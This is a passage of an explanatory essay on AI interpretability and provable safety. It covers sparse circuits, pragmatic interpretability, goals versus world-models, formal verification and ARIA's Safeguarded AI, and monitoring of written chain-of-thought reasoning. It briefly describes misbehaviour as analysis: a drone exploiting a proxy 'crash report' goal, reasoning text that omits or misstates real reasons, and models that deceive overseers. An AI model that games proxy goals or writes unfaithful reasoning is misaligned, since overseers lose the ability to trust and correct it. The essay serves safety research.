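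These predictions are stronger evidence of understanding than a neat diagram, because Gao and colleagues used the circuit to find errors they hadn't already seen. But they explained only three circuits by hand, chosen partly because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The main parts of the bracket circuit had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers think it would be hard to find this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

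*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the weights left in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. The same weight can still do different things in different circuits, so one explanation per weight may not be enough.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models, though more readable, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Making a model sparser without making it larger also reduced its ability. Making it larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved its ability and readability, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and GPT-3 has thousands of times as many parameters.

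Better training methods could reduce the computation sparse models need, but Gao and colleagues don't expect these models to match the most capable dense ones. They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with a translator between them at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. In a second test, the effect on whether the dense model ended a line of code with a colon was weaker.

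Another approach is to name some of the model's parts before training. In a *concept bottleneck*, a network scores a list of named concepts and produces its output from those scores alone. A language model of this type might score "medicine", "past tense" and thousands of others before choosing each word. A reader could then look up which concepts had made a word more likely.

No list covers everything people write about, though. If every word has to depend on the list, the model can't use what the list omits. Designers can add an unnamed channel for the rest, but an unknown share of the model's knowledge may then pass through it. The layers that calculate the scores can also be as hard to understand as any others, as in the bird-recognition networks that Rudin's team built from prototypes.

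### What would count as success

Researchers disagree about the prospects of interpretability partly because they have different goals. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. That would require methods that can find problems nobody has thought to look for, but it wouldn't require understanding every weight.

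Full reverse engineering requires more. A review of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues treats it as dividing a network into parts, describing what they do and testing the descriptions. The analysis of the clock network nearly meets this standard. The graphs of Haiku meet it in places, but the error nodes have no description, and the tests are much coarser than the predictions drawn from the graphs.

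The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind has largely stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says it chooses problems that matter directly for making advanced AI go well, and measures progress on test tasks that stand in for those problems. Under this approach, a method succeeds if it helps with the task, even if most of the network remains unexplained.

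Nanda, who leads the team, had once hoped for more, but in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, with Robert Wiblin, he says, "This idea that we could fully understand the model hasn't really panned out." He doesn't expect anyone to understand models well enough to give the robust guarantees some people want. The standard suggested in the interview is to pick up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time, and to rely on other techniques for the rest.

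*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) supports the change of approach with an example from Anthropic, where researchers wanted to know how a Claude Sonnet model's awareness of being tested affected its behavior. Simple steering, which adds a chosen direction to the network's activity, worked better than more complex methods. If that is typical, a team could make useful progress without first finding the circuits involved.

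Others think this gives up too early. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody could have predicted the practical value of the most important scientific breakthroughs, such as Newton's and Darwin's. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, also objects to judging this research by its effect on a chosen safety measure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* fits their case fairly well, since its main result was a better way of looking at a network, with no obvious immediate use. But many long scientific projects have led nowhere, and the analogy with Darwin doesn't show whether this one will succeed.

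Some critics reject the goal of reverse engineering altogether. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott call mechanistic interpretability a "misguided quest" in the title of a commentary cited in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026). Some researchers in the field also think reverse engineering could fail. Gao and colleagues expect that even if their method scales well, it would produce extremely large and complicated circuits for complex behavior, which people might need automated tools to understand. They add that capable models may do some tasks in ways that have no simple description.

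The successes so far can't settle the question, because researchers mostly chose simple tasks, and the clock network's task had a short solution. Gao and colleagues propose building a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3. If the circuits for harder tasks in those models stayed small, or reused a limited set of familiar parts, the pessimists would have a much weaker case.

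## What people need to understand for an AI to be safe

An engineer who wants a safe delivery drone doesn't have to read everything its world-model contains about streets and weather. Suppose the drone must choose between two routes. For the short route, the world-model predicts a 98% chance that the parcel arrives on time and a 2% chance that the drone crashes. For the long route, it predicts a 99.9% chance that the parcel arrives late and a 0.1% chance of a crash. The drone's goals are three numbers: 10 points for a parcel on time, 7 for a late one and −100 for a crash. Its decision procedure multiplies each value by its probability, adds the results and picks the route with the higher total. The short route scores 7.8 and the long one about 6.9, so the drone takes the short one.

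If the engineer finds this reckless, she can raise the penalty for a crash to 1,000. The short route then scores −10.2 and the long one about 6.0, so the drone takes the long route. She has changed its behavior without altering the world-model, which may have a billion parameters.

The argument that the difficulty comes from the learned content is mostly about world-models. It applies less to people who want to read only the goals and the decision procedure. It may apply even less to people who would accept a guarantee that the drone won't crash, regardless of how it works inside.

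### Short goals and a huge world-model

When Byrnes asked whether black tires would appear in the source code, several people answered that Yudkowsky had probably never minded an unreadable world-model. One of them described a design he might have preferred, in which one module would turn sense data into beliefs in a known format, and a known algorithm would update them. Another module would propose actions, and a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a score, would grade them. People couldn't read all the beliefs, but they could prove theorems about each module and run experiments on it.

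The clearest theoretical example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations, and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. If only two programs fit the observations, one of 10 bits and one of 12, the shorter has four times the weight, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs. But its definition takes only a few lines, and stays the same length however much AIXI learns.

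As another participant remembered it, MIRI's early plan relied on a similar division. A small team would work out the mathematics of an AI that could improve itself without changing its goals. The team would then write an approximation of humanity's values into a weak AI and add temporary safeguards. People might be unable to understand the final version, but they would have a proof that it still had the goals they gave it. This participant thought the plan had been wildly optimistic. Someone else thought it might become feasible with an AI strong enough to help with the proofs.

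A readable decision procedure doesn't make each decision easy to understand. In the discussion that led Wei Dai's critics and defenders to debate unreadable pseudocode, a participant imagined asking two chess players, a human and a program, to explain a move. The human says she wanted to be more aggressive and plans to bring out her bishop next. The program's answer is that it examined 918,912 moves and replies, and this move had the smallest possible loss. A researcher replied that the human's explanation is better for finding mistakes in her chess, while the program's is better for finding mistakes in how it chooses moves, such as not looking far enough ahead. The program's explanation is also less likely to be made up. Mistakes in how a program chooses moves may matter more for safety because they affect every game.

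A participant in the discussion of Byrnes's question argued that the older research had assumed people could detach an AI's decision procedure from its world-model and connect it to a different one. It had also assumed that the procedure would be short and readable, and would come closer to an ideal theory of decisions as AI improved. None of this turned out to be true of language models, which mix knowledge and decision-making in a single network. They learn concepts such as "hypothesis" and "cause" during training, in the same untidy way as they learn "tire", so an engineer can't find a few numbers to change.

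This may overstate how thoroughly the two are mixed. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 relied on a small, partly readable share of its activity to combine facts, but not for simpler tasks. However, that share contains whatever the model is currently working with, and nobody has shown that it contains a separate list of goals. Another participant hoped that researchers would find something like AIXI's structure inside a trained network and replace the learned values with ones that people had written, but nobody has done this yet.

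### Goals need terms from the world-model

Even if engineers could replace an AI's goals, the new goals would have to refer to variables in its world-model. For example, a drone that loses 1,000 points for a crash needs a variable that means "crash". People who write a model by hand define that variable themselves, but if an algorithm learned the model, engineers have to search its unnamed variables for the closest match.

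Suppose she picks one that actually tracks whether the drone will send a crash report. Every crash in training produced a report, so the two seemed identical. Now the drone considers a third route, through a valley with no radio signal, where it will crash 5% of the time and otherwise deliver on time. The true score is 9.5 − 50 = −40.5. But the world-model correctly predicts that no report will arrive, so the drone scores the route at 9.5 and chooses it over the long route, which scores 6.0. This is the most dangerous of the three routes, yet the drone's goals and arithmetic look sensible to anyone who reads them.

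The participant who proposed replacing a network's values expected this problem. The network might have no concept of what we care about, or its concept might differ slightly from ours, and a powerful AI would find the cases where the difference mattered. He thought it might be safer to look for the concept of *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, because people could then fix small mistakes later. But he expected that concept to be harder to find. A researcher who studies AIXI agreed that mismatched concepts were the very hard part. AIXI's beliefs can be any program, so nobody knows what form a concept such as "kindness" would take in them.

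Strange beliefs can also make an AI with clear goals act strangely. For example, an AI that wants paperclips might come to believe that it lives in a simulation whose operators will make real paperclips if it does some particular thing. It would then do that thing, whatever it was. One reply is that this isn't a problem if we are confident that the world-model is true, but we could be confident of that only if we had checked the relevant beliefs.

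If an AI has a short, readable set of goals, people need to understand less of its world-model. They still need to understand the concepts that the goals refer to, and any beliefs that could make a bad action look good. The concepts might be few, but the beliefs are harder to limit because almost any belief could make a bad action look good.

### Knowing how a model was trained

Understanding the learning algorithm is much easier, but it gives less assurance about the finished model. The measure that language models learn to reduce in their initial training fits on one line:

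loss = −log₂(probability the model gave to the word that came next)

The loss is 1 bit if the model gave the right word a probability of 1/2, and 2 bits if the probability was 1/4. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss. From this we can infer that the model will become good at predicting text, but we can't infer what it will do when a company gives it a job and access to tools.

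Wyeth argues in *Glass box learners want to be black box* that a trained transformer may pursue something that merely coincided with low loss during training, even though transformers in a sense simply optimize their loss. Wyeth suspects that the simplest algorithms for intelligence would have the same problem.

Suppose we train a network to play a game in which it gets a point for reaching a coin, and the coin is always at the right end of the level. A network that has learned to go to the coin will get the same score as one that has learned to run to the right. If we then put the coin in the middle, the network that learned to run to the right will go past it. We can understand every line of the learning algorithm and still have to test or inspect the network to find out which one we have.

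A short algorithm can still help with safety. A commenter on Wyeth's essay pointed out that people who understand a design can rule out particular failures. For instance, they could limit how an AI handles tiny probabilities, so that nobody can manipulate it by promising an astronomical reward. But the commenter added that understanding a design well often just means knowing how the AI will kill you, and another noted that people who understand a system can also make it more powerful. Wyeth still expects a deeper understanding of intelligence to help, because designers could choose more wisely what an AI optimizes. That benefit would come from the choice of target, so a complicated algorithm with the same target might be about as safe.

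### A manual as long as the model

If neither the goals nor the learning algorithm is enough, people will have to read some of the learned content. How much they need to read came up in a discussion of Lee Sharkey's "Sparsify" agenda, a plan for breaking networks into sparse parts with short descriptions. A description can be sparse and as short as possible but still be long, and a critic argued that a 10-terabyte model would probably need a manual of about 10 terabytes.

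A defender of the agenda accepted the estimate but replied that AI could do most of the reading and that the amount people need to understand depends on their purpose. Checking a model for deception might require explaining only 0.0001% of it, enough to recognize when the parts responsible for deception are active. Other purposes, such as developing methods that keep working while training changes the network, might require explaining almost all of it.

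At six bytes a word, a 10-terabyte manual has about 1.7 trillion words. Sarkar's reader, who needed just under 4,000 years to read GPT-3's training text, would need about 27,000 years to read the manual. But 0.0001% of the manual is only 10 megabytes, which the same reader could read in ten days.

This enormous difference is the best reason to think that people could check a model for safety without understanding most of what it has learned. But the percentage was only an illustration, and the auditor would need to know which ten days' worth to read. She would also want some assurance that nothing in the other 99.9999% could deceive her in a way she hadn't thought of.

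Auditors could also wait for suspicious cases and explain only those. The participant who made up the chess example preferred this, because he expected an AI to deceive people mainly when an unusual input made it behave strangely. The researcher replied that before releasing a system, we want reason to believe it will behave well in situations we can't simulate. We need both, and explaining single decisions helps us investigate suspicious cases but doesn't give us that assurance before release.

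### A proof instead of an explanation

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that people can require an AI to prove that its recommended actions are safe, even if they don't understand how it works. No AI can prove a mathematical falsehood, however intelligent it is. The AI could write the program and the proof, while people would decide what the program must do and control the proof checker, which can be as short as 300 lines of Python.

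*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety design with three parts. A world-model predicts what each of the AI's actions would lead to, and a specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that the AI meets the specification if the world-model is right, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it won't. The world-model is separate from the AI's own and has to cover only what matters for the specification.

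The proof can be quite simple even if the AI isn't. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research program, gives the example of *Lyapunov functions*. Suppose a neural network controls a boiler, and x is how many degrees the water is from its target temperature. A verifier proves that each minute, whatever the temperature, the network's action reduces x² to at most 81% of what it was. The error then shrinks by at least 10% a minute, so a boiler that starts 10 degrees off will be within 1 degree after 22 minutes. The proof doesn't explain how the network works, but we don't need to know that for this purpose.

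But the proof relies on a model of how water heats up. If the model leaves out that somebody might open a valve, the water may go cold even though the proof is valid. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but 37% if ε is one in a thousand.

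People therefore need to trust the world-model, and Dalrymple and colleagues say it should ideally be understandable. This brings back the problem the proof was supposed to avoid. Engineers can write a model of a boiler by hand, and have done so for aircraft controllers, but a model of everything a general AI might affect would have to include people. A highly accurate model of human behavior would itself be a general AI, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that it could also be readable.

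One proposal is to allow for everything a person might do, rather than predict what she will do. Nobody can run faster than 13 meters a second, so a drone that takes 5 seconds to land won't hit anyone on foot if nobody is within 65 meters when it starts. This model is easy to understand, but a drone that relied on it could hardly ever land in a city. The method is much less promising for a chatbot. If the model allows for every possible reaction to a piece of advice, no advice counts as safe, and to exclude some reactions we need to understand psychology. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could construct a model that safely covers everything a mind might do.

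Biology may be just as hard to understand. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, we couldn't measure the starting conditions accurately enough. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likens the requirements of some proposals to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

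Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world-model at least makes them explicit. That is a real advantage. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, a sufficiently accurate world-model must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because the accurate model might exist only inside a network that nobody can read.

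The specification raises the same difficulty as the drone's goals. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and an easily measured substitute for "harm" can fail once an AI optimizes for it, as the crash reports did. Engineers can have an algorithm learn what people mean by harm, but the result is usually another unreadable model. But Dalrymple and colleagues list much narrower specifications that would be valuable now, such as requiring that a DNA synthesizer provably can't make certain pathogens.

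### Turning networks into ordinary code

Tegmark and Omohundro also want to replace most deployed networks. They expect language models to be too messy to verify easily, and argue that networks are better than ordinary programs mainly at learning. Training can calculate which way to adjust each parameter, but there is no comparable way to improve a Python program a little at a time. Once a network has found a good algorithm, an ordinary program could run it just as well.

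In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which a network learned to add. An automated process then analyzed the network and wrote Python code for the same algorithm. The researchers used Dafny, a language for verified programs, to prove that the code adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training data.

Addition has a short algorithm and an exact definition of success. But code extracted from a whole language model would have to contain the facts about tires, so Byrnes's objection would apply to it. Tegmark and Omohundro also worry that an AI able to turn all its own knowledge into code might have to be as intelligent as the AI they want to control. They therefore prefer to have a second AI extract the code using mechanistic interpretability.

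*Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* argues that because computers have a finite number of states, a safety property that has no proof can be violated, and a powerful AI may find out how. But even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, so a system could be safe and have a proof that nobody ever finds. People may therefore have to decide whether to use a system when they know neither a proof that it is safe nor a way to make it fail.

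### From guaranteed AI to verified software

Safeguarded AI, Ammann's program at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has a budget of £59 million. Dalrymple was its first director. The program set out to show that AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions.

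The plan changed because AI improved faster than Dalrymple had expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that the program stopped choosing a team to develop specialized AI for writing models and proofs because he now expected ordinary AI models to acquire many of those skills soon. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into tools, and later canceled a planned second round of projects on physical systems. By May 2026, Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

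The program now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announces £22 million for eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware is secure, including code on millions of Android devices. This work has good precedents. Components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by security testers, even when running aboard a manned helicopter. A firewall is also a much easier subject than a person, because it deals mostly with messages whose format people defined.

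This work is useful, but most of it concerns the software around an AI, or the software an AI writes, and not the AI's own judgment. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to develop verified software but says it is no substitute for work on AI safety. Ammann writes that as machines take over the proofs, trust will increasingly depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit carefully. The program is therefore also funding better ways to find hidden assumptions and unusual cases. People would have far less to read than the whole system, but they would be reading the part where a misunderstanding does the most damage.

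### Reasoning in writing

Today's most capable language models already resemble a transparent design in one way. They write out their reasoning before they answer, so people or other programs can check it for signs of trouble.

The text a model writes while reasoning is part of its computation. A network with 80 layers can carry out at most 80 layers' worth of consecutive steps before it chooses the next token. If a problem needs more steps, some intermediate results have to pass through the text. Designers could instead feed the network's internal numbers straight back into it. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries less than 17 bits, while 5,000 numbers of 16 bits each carry 80,000. Making a model reason in words therefore greatly reduces how much information it can feed back at each step, but lets people read that information.

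This approach can work even if the world-model is very large, because nobody is trying to read all of it. A reader sees only some of what the model used in a particular case, much as the human chess player mentioned her bishop and not everything she knew about chess. Like her explanation, the text may leave things out or give reasons that weren't the real ones.

Written reasoning can also become less informative from one model to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that *monitorability*, roughly how much a reader can tell about a model's behavior from its reasoning, had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. Each new round of training can change how readable a model's reasoning is, whereas a small decision tree stays readable until somebody changes it. Developers who rely on written reasoning therefore have to measure monitorability again for every model, and they may sometimes have to give up some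 capability to preserve it.

### Which claims survive

The argument that models are hard to understand because of their learned content weakens some claims for transparent designs much more than others.

| Claim for transparent designs | Effect of the argument | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| With rules, trees or Bayesian networks, people could read everything a human-level AI knows | Defeats it | There would be too many facts to read in any format |
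| People who understand the learning algorithm know what the trained model will do | Defeats it | Behavior also depends on what the model learned |
| Inspection finds faults that testing misses | Weakens it | People can read only a little of a huge model, and have to know where to look |
| People can check an AI's goals without reading its world-model | Weakens it | The goals refer to concepts in the world-model |
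| A proof of safety can replace an understanding of the AI | Weakens it | People still have to understand the specification and the world-model behind the proof |
| For narrow jobs, such as judging loan applications, people should prefer a model they can read | Leaves it standing | A small model may hold all the knowledge the job needs |
| Networks add difficulties, such as superposition, that other designs avoid | Leaves it standing | These difficulties come on top of the amount of content |
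| Restricting how people build a system makes it easier to prove things about | Leaves it standing | The argument doesn't affect systems with exact specifications, though nobody has built a general AI this way |
| An AI that reasons in readable text is easier to oversee | Leaves it standing | Readers follow one case at a time, as long as the text stays informative |
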